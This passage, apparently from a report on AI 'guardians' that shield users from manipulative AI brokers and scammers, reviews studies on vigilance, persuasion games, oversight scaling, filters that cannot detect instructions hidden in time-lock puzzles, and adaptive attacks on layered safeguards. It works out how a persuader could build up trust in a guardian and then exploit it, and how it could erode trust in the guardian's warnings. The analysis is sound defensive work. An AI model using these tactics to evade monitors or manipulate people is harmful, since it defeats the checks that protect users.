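The pessimistic argument is more convincing if weaker models are also worse at recognising bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for *vigilance*, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. The models had to navigate dangerous websites, avoid scams while shopping and decide which code changes to accept. They worked alone or with an adviser that knew the right answers and either helped or misled them.

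On average, the models solved 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with harmful advice. A model's unaided score did not significantly predict its score with harmful advice (*r* = 0.28, *p* = 0.25). Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 0% on the websites but only from 70% to 60% on the code. The adviser ran on GPT-5, which is older than all six models it misled. A persuader can evidently win without being more capable overall, at least when it knows the answers and its target doesn't.

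The models could recognise the harmful advice when asked about it directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated harmful suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. This fits the finding that a guardian can protect a user that runs on the same model, because a guardian's job is to judge the advice, which these models failed to do unprompted.

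Robinson and colleagues then built a *vigilance harness* that asks it for them. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The harness also keeps an estimate *λ*, between 0 and 1, of how useful the adviser is. After a suggestion with value *v*, it calculates

*q* = *λ*(1 + *v*) / [*λ*(1 + *v*) + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *v*)]

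and moves *λ* part of the way towards *q*:

new *λ* = *λ* + ½|*v*|(*q* − *λ*).

If the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when *λ* is higher than *τ*, the model's estimated success rate without advice. This raised success under harmful advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17. A simple warning in the prompt raised success under harmful advice by 18 points and lowered it under helpful advice by 16.

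The formulas show why the harness misses some helpful advice and how a persuader could exploit the harness. Suppose *λ* starts at 0.5 and *τ* is 0.71, the models' average success rate alone. If every suggestion gets the average value for helpful advice, *λ* doesn't exceed *τ* until the fourth, so the harness wouldn't follow the first three. After five such suggestions, a harmful sixth with a value of −0.47 would lower *λ* only to 0.74, and the harness would follow it. A persuader that knows this rule can give helpful advice until the harness trusts it, then give harmful advice, without being more capable than the guardian.

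Newer models aren't reliably more vigilant. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 27% of knowledge questions correctly under sustained misleading persuasion, and that newer open models were increasingly inclined to agree with whoever was talking to them. A guardian that never talks to the broker avoids some of this pressure.

### Persuading and resisting

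Persuading and resisting may also be separate skills. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) uses a game in which one model has ten turns to talk another out of as much of its $100 as possible. Eight models played both roles across 280 games. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading but fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting and fifth at persuading.

The correlation between the two skills was 0.33 and not statistically significant. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.85, so the study doesn't show that the skills are unrelated.

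The defenders had a clearer advantage. Sakhawat and Sadab used *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Every model's rating for resistance was higher than its rating for persuasion, by 216 points on average. Some of that gap comes from the rules, because the defender starts with the money and wins by never handing it over. But a customer with savings has the same advantage, since doing nothing usually keeps the money safe, while an employee whose boss needs a decision by noon does not.

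### Skill against general ability

Measuring how the gap in ability matters requires varying the ability of both sides. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with four games between a guard and an attacker. They gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an attacker, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

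| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, guards faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, attackers hardly at all |

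Only Backdoor Code fits the pessimistic argument. More capable attackers did better there because they more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were stealthier. The guards caught working backdoors about equally often, whoever wrote them.

Debate offers only limited reassurance about guardians. Both debaters try to persuade the judge, so an equally improved opponent can offset one side's gains in persuasiveness, but a guardian usually hears only the broker. The researchers also used models from early 2025 or earlier and prompted the attackers instead of training them, so a determined attacker might gain more from greater ability than these did.

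Their method nevertheless clarifies what the capability gap can do. Suppose the guard has general rating *g* and the attacker has *g* + Δ, where Δ is the gap. If their skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, with slopes *m*_G and *m*_H and starting points *b*_G and *b*_H, the guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^([*b*_H + *m*_H(*g* + Δ) − *b*_G − *m*_G·*g*] / 400)).

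For a given guard, how much a gap in general ability matters depends only on *m*_H, the rate at which the attacker's general ability becomes skill at this game. If the two sides would be evenly matched without a gap, a guard facing an attacker with a 400-point lead has a 9% chance of winning when *m*_H is 1, 24% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0.

The gap alone also isn't enough to predict the result. If *m*_G is larger than *m*_H, as in Mafia, equal progress on both sides favours the guard even though the gap stays the same. A guardian's developer therefore needs to know both slopes, and nobody has measured either for persuasion when a guardian is present.

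Engels and colleagues also estimate success rates between 9.4% and 51.7% at a 400-point gap, but for a different arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The highest rate is for Debate, where a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

### Filters with less computing power than the model they guard

A mathematical result seems to support the pessimistic argument more strongly than any experiment does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that reads prompts before they reach a large language model and rejects those that would produce harmful output. The filter has to let innocent prompts through. Its developer can query the model during training but can't see inside it.

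Informally, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to create but take a minimum amount of computation to solve. In the standard example, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

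In the proof, the adversary hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random from several plausible ones. The adversary uses the puzzle to determine those choices, which is why the theorem needs varied prompts. The large model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. The faster filter runs out of time before it can detect that there is an instruction.

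Two further versions rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time. In one, the sender and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that is available even to the filter, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. Their theorems show that such filters can't protect some models, but don't show that this is true of every model. They argue that the result still matters because weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016.

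The theorem is less relevant to a guardian that advises a person. The hidden instruction works only because its recipient can decode it, and a customer can't extract a puzzle from a broker's choice of words and solve it. Whatever persuades the customer has to be in the meaning of the text, which the guardian can also read. The guardian must be able to understand how the message would affect a person, but it doesn't need to match the persuader's computing power. The theorem would be more relevant if the customer had delegated the purchase to an AI agent much more powerful than the guardian.

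Another of their theorems is closer to the guardian's case because it covers a model's output, which includes a broker's messages. For every model, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, so a capability gap doesn't cause the failure.

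This result adds a computational limit on detectors to the statistical one. Even if honest and manipulative messages differ in principle, a guardian might be unable to compute the difference. A financial product whose risks are spread over thousands of linked contracts could be an example. But the proof relies on a standard of harm chosen to suit its purpose, and it gives no reason to think ordinary sales talk is this hard to judge.

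### What each side has in its favour

The third premise fails whenever the guardian can consult outside records that even a very capable broker can't change, such as a register of fees. The guardian may also know that the broker earns a commission.

Knowing this helps only if the guardian uses it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, asked models to judge products from 300 sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos. The models accounted for the speakers' motives much less well than in simple tests (*r* < 0.2), partly because they didn't base their judgements on the speakers' trustworthiness or what they stood to gain. A designer should therefore explicitly ask the guardian about the broker's incentives.

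Outside facts also matter more to a guardian because its users are poor judges of accuracy. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with people's sense that it had lied (*r* = 0.05).

The persuader has the advantage of moving second. It can study a guardian that is already in use, as the attackers of published detectors did. A persuader with many targets may also need only one success, although every message in that pitch has to pass. If each of *k* messages passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one whole pitch past the guardians of *n* customers is

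1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*.

With *p* = 50% and ten messages, the broker has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding with any one customer and a 62% chance of succeeding with at least one of 1,000. A scammer with many targets might accept those odds, but someone trying to manipulate one particular person wouldn't.

The guardian may also have the easier task. A persuader has to write something that gets past the guardian, persuades the user and fits the conversation, while the guardian only has to decide whether to warn. The models that followed harmful advice but recognised it as harmful when asked are evidence for this. The guardian is at a disadvantage when it has to check facts, because a broker can invent a past return in seconds and disproving it may take research. Good records reduce that disadvantage.

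A guardian can help without winning the argument, by getting the customer to wait and check the claims or ask someone else. In Sakhawat and Sadab's game, models that asked for proof kept more of their money, and so, to a lesser degree, did models that stalled. Outright refusals were associated with slightly worse results. If the persuader had got nothing by the fifth turn, its chance of getting anything later was below 4%. These are only correlations, and the defenders that lasted five turns may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

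Persuasion also fades. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody measured how much of the effect faded overnight, though a guardian could more realistically ask for a delay of one night than of several months. A patient persuader can also use the delay to send more messages, and romance scammers plan to send them for weeks.

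### Measuring protection as the gap grows

For a persuader model *a*, a guardian model *g* and a level of knowledge *k*, define protection as

*R*(*a*, *g*, *k*) = *V*₀(*a*) − *V*(*a*, *g*, *k*),

where *V*₀ is the persuader's success without a guardian and *V* its success with one. Wachowiak and colleagues varied *g* in their simulations of static persuaders. A test of the pessimistic argument would have to vary *a* and *g* separately and repeat each pairing with a persuader that knows nothing of the guardian, one that knows which guardian it faces and one that has a copy.

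If protection falls steadily as *a* becomes more capable, and falls faster when the persuader knows the guardian, the capability gap matters. If weak and strong persuaders both defeat the guardian once they have a copy, access matters and the gap doesn't. If protection falls at first and then levels off, the persuaders may have reached *V*\*, and the guardian's developer can learn how much protection remains. Each pairing should allow the same number of tries, because giving stronger persuaders more tries would exaggerate the gap's importance. The test should also hold the false alarm rate constant, or a stronger guardian could look better just by warning more often.

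Such an experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the persuader's success rate from 30% to 40% between two groups. Testing four persuaders against four guardians at three levels of knowledge would take 48 groups, or nearly 17,000 people, plus those without a guardian. Researchers could first use simulated users to choose a few pairings worth testing with people.

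Researchers could test the second premise without participants. They could give models of different strengths the same set of messages, ask each model which ones a particular guardian will flag, and compare the predictions with the guardian's verdicts. If accuracy hardly rises with general ability, a persuader without a copy of the guardian gains little from a larger model.

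## Defences that still work when the persuader knows them

A guardian that millions of people use can't stay secret, so its developer should judge it by how well it works against a persuader that has studied it. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and makes the best reply. Here the developer is the leader and the persuader is the follower.

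As before, let *V*(*m*, *g*) be the persuader's success rate with strategy *m* against guardian *g*, and let *m*\*(*g*) be the strategy that works best against *g*. The developer wants the guardian that minimises

*V*(*m*\*(*g*), *g*) + the cost of *g* to its users,

where the cost includes false alarms, delays and lost freedom. A test with static persuaders leaves out the reply.

### Scoring a defence after the reply

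The idea comes from research on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game in which a spammer disguises a message only if they gain more by getting it through than they lose by disguising it. In one experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter that anticipated the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

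That recovery depended on the filter adapting last, while the simulated spammer was still targeting the ordinary filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words typical of honest mail until the filter associated them with spam, then stopped using them until it no longer did.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) presents a way to choose a spam filter on the assumption that senders will know it and adapt. The method calculates how senders would change their emails in response to each possible filter, then picks the filter that makes the fewest serious errors on the changed emails. Trained on old emails and tested on later ones, it beat standard filters on three of four collections. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, there was little difference, probably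 because the spam had hardly changed. However, the spammers in these collections were adapting to the filters in use at the time, so the experiment did not test the new filter against the spammers' best response to it.

Nobody can be sure of having found the strongest attack on a guardian. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards against jailbreaks. The strongest safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, let through 3% of attempts by one adaptive attack and 19% by another, though the second made only about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer who ran only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the safeguard.

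### Two checks and a secret choice

Suppose a guardian has two checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate. The broker has copies of both and can rewrite any message to pass either one, but not both. The table shows how well three guardians perform against the broker's best reply.

| Guardian | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check, which the broker knows | 0% | 5% |
| One check, chosen secretly at random | 50% | 5% |
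| Both checks | 100% | 9.75% |

The last false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², assuming the two checks make their errors independently. It falls to 5% if the same honest messages set off both checks, and rises to 10% if no honest message sets off both.

If the guardian picks its check at random, the broker can know everything about it except which check it will use next. That hidden choice is the closest an ordinary guardian comes to having a cipher's key, but it is a weak key because the broker guesses right half the time. If each message can pass at most *j* of *k* checks, a randomly chosen check catches at least 1 − *j*/*k* of messages. With ten checks, that is 90% if each message can pass only one, and 10% if each can pass nine.

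Choosing a new check for each message is better than choosing one for the whole conversation. If all ten messages in a pitch need a disguise, the pitch gets past all ten checks only about once in 1,000 times. If the broker manipulates in only one of the ten, its chance of getting past the guardian is 50% again. With either method, if the guardian's errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of honest ten-message conversations.

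This result depends heavily on the assumption that no message passes both checks. If the broker could find such a message for 90% of its pitches, similar to the success rate of adaptive attacks against most published detectors, choosing a check at random would catch only 5% of manipulative messages, and running both would catch 10%. These rates are almost the same as the false alarm rates, so the customer would learn almost nothing from a warning. The guardian would still help if changing a pitch to pass both checks made it less effective at selling funds.

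Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, in their model of the contest between attacker and classifier, a randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one. In a test on small images, their randomised classifier labelled 55% correctly under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a standard classifier trained on attacks. However, later attacks have broken many image defences that at first looked strong.

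*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a game in which an attacker chooses an action *v*, earns a reward *R*(*v*) and loses a fixed amount if the defender detects it. The defender doesn't know whether it faces an attacker or a normal user, and is penalised for false alarms. When neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender picks at random from a small set of thresholds on the attacker's reward, and flags actions that would earn an attacker a lot. The attacker imitates normal users, but only in the actions that earn the attacker the most.

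This suggests that a guardian should pay most attention to the decisions from which a dishonest broker could profit most, however honest the broker sounds. The model assumes that both sides know how normal users behave and what each attack is worth. A bank could estimate both for transfers, but this is harder for an attempt to influence whom someone hires.

### Guardians that share blind spots

A customer could run several guardians from different companies and hope that a message that fools one won't fool the others. If each of two guardians misses a share *p* of manipulative messages, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

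*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two detectors each miss 10% of manipulative messages, both miss the same message 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and about 6% of the time if the correlation between their misses is 0.56.

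Weaker models shared fewer errors. In a group of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21. By the researchers' formula, *n* judges then carry as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, or about 3.5 for these ten. Between a frontier model and a small open one, the correlation was only 0.07. Pairing a strong guardian with a weak one may therefore help more than adding a second strong one. The weak guardian also makes more errors of its own, however. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

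Different customers' private guardians may also share many errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed, and their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average between different models. A guardian trained on one person's letters would differ more than this, but if it starts from a public model, the broker can still look for weaknesses inherited from it.

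The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or underlying design. Switching to another type of system may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

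None of these comparisons involved a persuader searching for errors that the judges share. Alotaibi and Ahmed did attack combined safeguards, and none of their four pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. A combination of six safeguards that excluded the strongest one let through 57% of attacks. The best of the six let through 65% alone, and the rate predicted from separate tests was 47% for the combination.

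False alarms also rose more than the separate tests suggested. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of harmless prompts. All seven together refused 83%, because some safeguards changed the input to others. The protected model was old and weak, and jailbreaks aren't manipulation, so the figures don't apply to guardians. But they show why a developer can't calculate the performance of two combined checks from their separate results, the way the example with 100% and 9.75% does.

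### Hiding verdicts and limiting tries

The customer needs the guardian's verdict to decide, while the broker uses it to learn what to change. Sending the verdict only to the customer helps until the broker's operator opens a customer account and can see verdicts too.

A developer can also make the guardian's verdicts partly random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) studied a filter that randomises its verdicts according to its confidence, so a message rated 80% likely to be legitimate passes 80% of the time. An attacker can average out the randomness by sending the same message repeatedly. The developer can prevent that by always giving the same message the same verdict, but the attacker can then send many slightly different versions. Random verdicts also make the guardian worse for the customer, who gets only one verdict per message.

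Limiting the number of tries burdens honest users less. The searches that beat published detectors needed a median of 21 to 46 queries. At ten test messages a day, those searches would take three to five days with one account, or less than a day with five. The limit therefore deters a seller that can open accounts cheaply less than it deters someone manipulating a single target. Customers who receive more messages than the limit allows will have some go unchecked, unless the limit counts only requests to test a draft.

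Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the guardian on the customer's own device to protect privacy. No such limit is possible in that case, because the broker can run the same model.

### Retraining on new attacks

Retraining teaches a guardian to recognise a disguise once the developer has seen enough examples of it. A guardian that never changes will fall behind. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a leading guard model that blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts. The model did much worse on disguised versions unseen in training, so the paper argues for continual updates.

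How much updating helps depends on how often updates come and how quickly the broker can find a new pitch that works. Suppose each update catches every pitch in use, and the broker needs two days to find a new one. The broker then has a working pitch 93% of the time if updates come every 30 days, and half the time if they come every four. An automated search could shorten the two days to minutes, and then even daily updates would hardly matter unless each one also ruled out many future pitches.

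The developer also needs to know which conversations were manipulative. Victims of a fake investment eventually notice that their money is gone, but a customer who bought an overpriced fund because of selective facts may never find out they were misled, so the developer gets no example to train the guardian on. As the oscillating spam filter shows, a guardian trained only on the latest attacks may also stop detecting older ones. Keeping old examples in the training data prevents some of this, but the broker can still corrupt that data by reporting honest rivals as manipulators.

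### Rewriting messages and reading whole conversations

A weaker model could paraphrase the broker's messages before the customer reads them. This would remove much of the flattery and urgency, and any effect that depends on exact wording. It would not correct a false fee or restore an awkward fact the broker left out, because a faithful paraphrase repeats only the claims in the original.

None of the experiments with guardians tested paraphrasing. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, which is loosely related to paraphrasing, scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. On one model, it completely stopped the fixed attack it was designed for but gave no measurable protection against an adaptive attack. On a less protected model, the adaptive attack succeeded 65% of the time with this safeguard and 74% with none. A broker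 could likewise adapt to paraphrasing by running drafts through a copy of the paraphrasing model and keeping the pitches that still persuade.

Paraphrasing also alters every honest message. It could turn "guaranteed unless the fund closes" into "guaranteed", or take the warmth out of a friend's letter. The customer would need the original for anything with legal force. The paraphrasing model also reads hostile text, so separating instructions from data matters as much for it as for the guardian.

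Reading the whole conversation is more promising, because the persuader then has to make the order of its messages look honest as well as each message. The guardian can also issue one verdict per conversation, so it does not risk a false alarm on every message. However, the total-variation bound implies that the extra messages help only if they differ from honest ones. A persuader can also move from a monitored chat to an unmonitored call. To follow it, the guardian would need access to nearly everything the customer says and hears.

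### Safeguards on the decision

All these defences are meant to recognise manipulation or change the message. Another approach is to limit what a persuaded person can do at once. These limits don't have to rely on analysing the conversation, so rewriting a pitch doesn't disable them, though the persuader can still look for ways around them.

| Safeguard | The persuader's likely reply | Cost to the user |
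|---|---|---|
| Check claims against independent records | Leave facts out, or make claims that no record covers | A few minutes per claim |
| Call back on a known number | Supply a false number, or sell something bad under its own name | A call and a short delay |
| Wait before deciding | Stay in touch until the wait ends | Some real deadlines missed |
| Limit spending | Ask for many small sums | Large purchases need planning |
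| Require a second person's consent | Persuade both, or turn them against each other | Less privacy and independence |

A spending limit is the easiest of these defences to evaluate. Suppose a scammer asks for $10,000 and succeeds 65% of the time without a guardian, so the average loss is $6,500. A guardian that lowers the success rate to 30% reduces the average loss to $3,000, but if the scammer learns to evade it completely, the loss returns to $6,500. A limit of $1,000 keeps the average loss to at most $650, even if the guardian catches nothing. In Dritsoula and colleagues' terms, the limit is a threshold on the attacker's reward.

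An AI scammer that wants $10,000 and knows about a $1,000 transfer limit can ask for $1,000 every week. It will have the full amount after ten weeks, although the customer will have had that long to notice. A limit therefore needs to cover a long period and all of a customer's accounts. Raising it should also take time, because otherwise the scammer only has to talk the customer into changing one setting. Such a limit will annoy someone buying a car and may be dangerous for someone who has to pay for an urgent operation.

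Calling back protects against impersonation. If a caller claims to be from the customer's bank, the customer hangs up and dials the number printed on the card. It doesn't matter how well the caller imitates the bank, provided the customer ignores any number the caller suggests. But calling back doesn't protect against the broker in the investment example, who really is the customer's broker.

Checking claims helps there, because the broker can't change a regulator's record of the fee. The broker's best response is to stop lying and rely on omissions, but that can make it less persuasive. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, restricting an AI to accurate claims removed between a third and two thirds of its effect. A standard set of questions limits the broker further. If the customer always looks up the fee, the five-year return and the cheapest comparable fund, the broker can't hide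 any of those facts. It can still choose what to reveal about anything the list doesn't cover.

A waiting period gives customers time to make such checks and to talk to other people. If a customer has a 30% chance each day of discovering something that stops the purchase, the chance of discovering it within three days is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The persuader's best reply is to lower the daily chance, for example by asking for secrecy or by chatting with the customer every evening. A rule that applies to all large purchases also weakens false deadlines, since a customer who is told "only until tonight" can't buy in time. Honest sellers with real deadlines lose sales too.

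Several legal systems already allow waiting periods, but usually only when someone suspects fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police who reasonably believe a person will send money to a scammer order banks to restrict that person's transfers for 30 days at a time, even if the person objects. This protects victims who no longer believe any warning, but it also stops adults who may be right from controlling their own money.

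These holds depend on detection, so a scammer that looks harmless to the bank doesn't trigger one. A rule that delays every payment above a fixed amount avoids this problem, but it affects far more honest payments. If someone makes 200 large payments in ten years and one goes to a scammer, the rule delays 199 payments unnecessarily. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a day's delay does, and for many transfers to a new investment platform it does almost none.

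If a second person must also consent, the persuader has to succeed twice. With a 65% chance of persuading each person, it persuades both 42% of the time if the outcomes are independent. They usually aren't, because the first person may believe the broker's arguments and pass them on enthusiastically. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for shared misses gives a 54% chance of persuading both. It helps if the second person hasn't talked to the broker and looks at the fund's documents before hearing the first person's opinion.

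Of these safeguards, requiring a second person's approval takes the most freedom from the user. The second person learns about private purchases, can refuse them for selfish reasons, and may even be the manipulator. A weaker version leaves the decision with the user. For example, American brokerages ask customers to name a trusted contact. The firm may call this person if it suspects exploitation, but the contact can't approve or block a trade. Users can also choose such rules in advance, while calm, and apply them only to large or irreversible decisions.

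None of the guardian experiments tested a waiting period, a spending limit or a second person's consent. The main argument for these defences is that they don't depend on the wording of the pitch. We don't know how much they would reduce losses to a persuader that plans around them.

### False alarms and lost trust

Safeguards on decisions also matter because adaptation makes warnings less believable. If a share *π* of conversations is manipulative, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are correct is

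*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In the earlier example, with 10 manipulative conversations among 1,000, a guardian detects 90% of manipulation and has a 5% false alarm rate, so about 15% of its warnings are correct. If manipulative brokers adapt and cut detection to 25%, the roughly 50 false alarms remain, and on average only 2.5 of 52 warnings are correct, which is less than 5%. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% with 90% detection and 0.25% with 25% detection.

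Running both checks in the earlier example doesn't solve this. Together they catch all 10 manipulative conversations but raise about 97 false alarms, so only 9% of the warnings are correct. Wachowiak and colleagues call false alarms the central challenge in deploying their guardian. Participants who had used it for four conversations rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but people might trust it less after a month of mostly mistaken warnings.

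A persuader can benefit from that loss of trust without doing anything, since honest brokers set off most of the false alarms. It can also tell the customer that the guardian objects to everything, which may be nearly true. Or it can cause false alarms on purpose by sending harmless messages that resemble manipulation. Dalvi and colleagues listed deliberate false alarms as a variant of their game to study in future work.

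Suppose a customer thinks the guardian is equally likely to be good, with half of its warnings correct, or poor, with 5% correct (the numbers are invented). The customer initially gives the next warning a 27.5% chance of being correct. After five warnings turn out to be wrong, a customer who updates by Bayes' rule gives the guardian only a 4% chance of being good and the next warning about a 7% chance of being correct. The persuader can then begin to manipulate. The risk of this strategy is that the customer may break off contact after the second warning without learning that it was false. It suits a patient persuader whom the customer already likes.

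A guardian can make this harder by withholding its weaker warnings. In simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues' guardian gave more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative agents as about honest ones, but its medium-risk warnings were 15 percentage points more common with honest agents. Dropping the medium-risk warnings would remove many false alarms, but the guardian would then give no warning about a persuader that stays just below the high-risk level.

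The guardian can also save its warnings for decisions that matter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 conversations lead to a large payment, including 8 of the 10 manipulative ones. If the guardian warns only about those 100, it raises about 5 false alarms instead of 50. Even if detection falls to 25%, about 30% of its warnings are correct. The customer gets no warning about the other two manipulative conversations, but has less to lose in them. If each warning also delays the payment by a day, the customer has time to check the claims even if they don't believe the warning.
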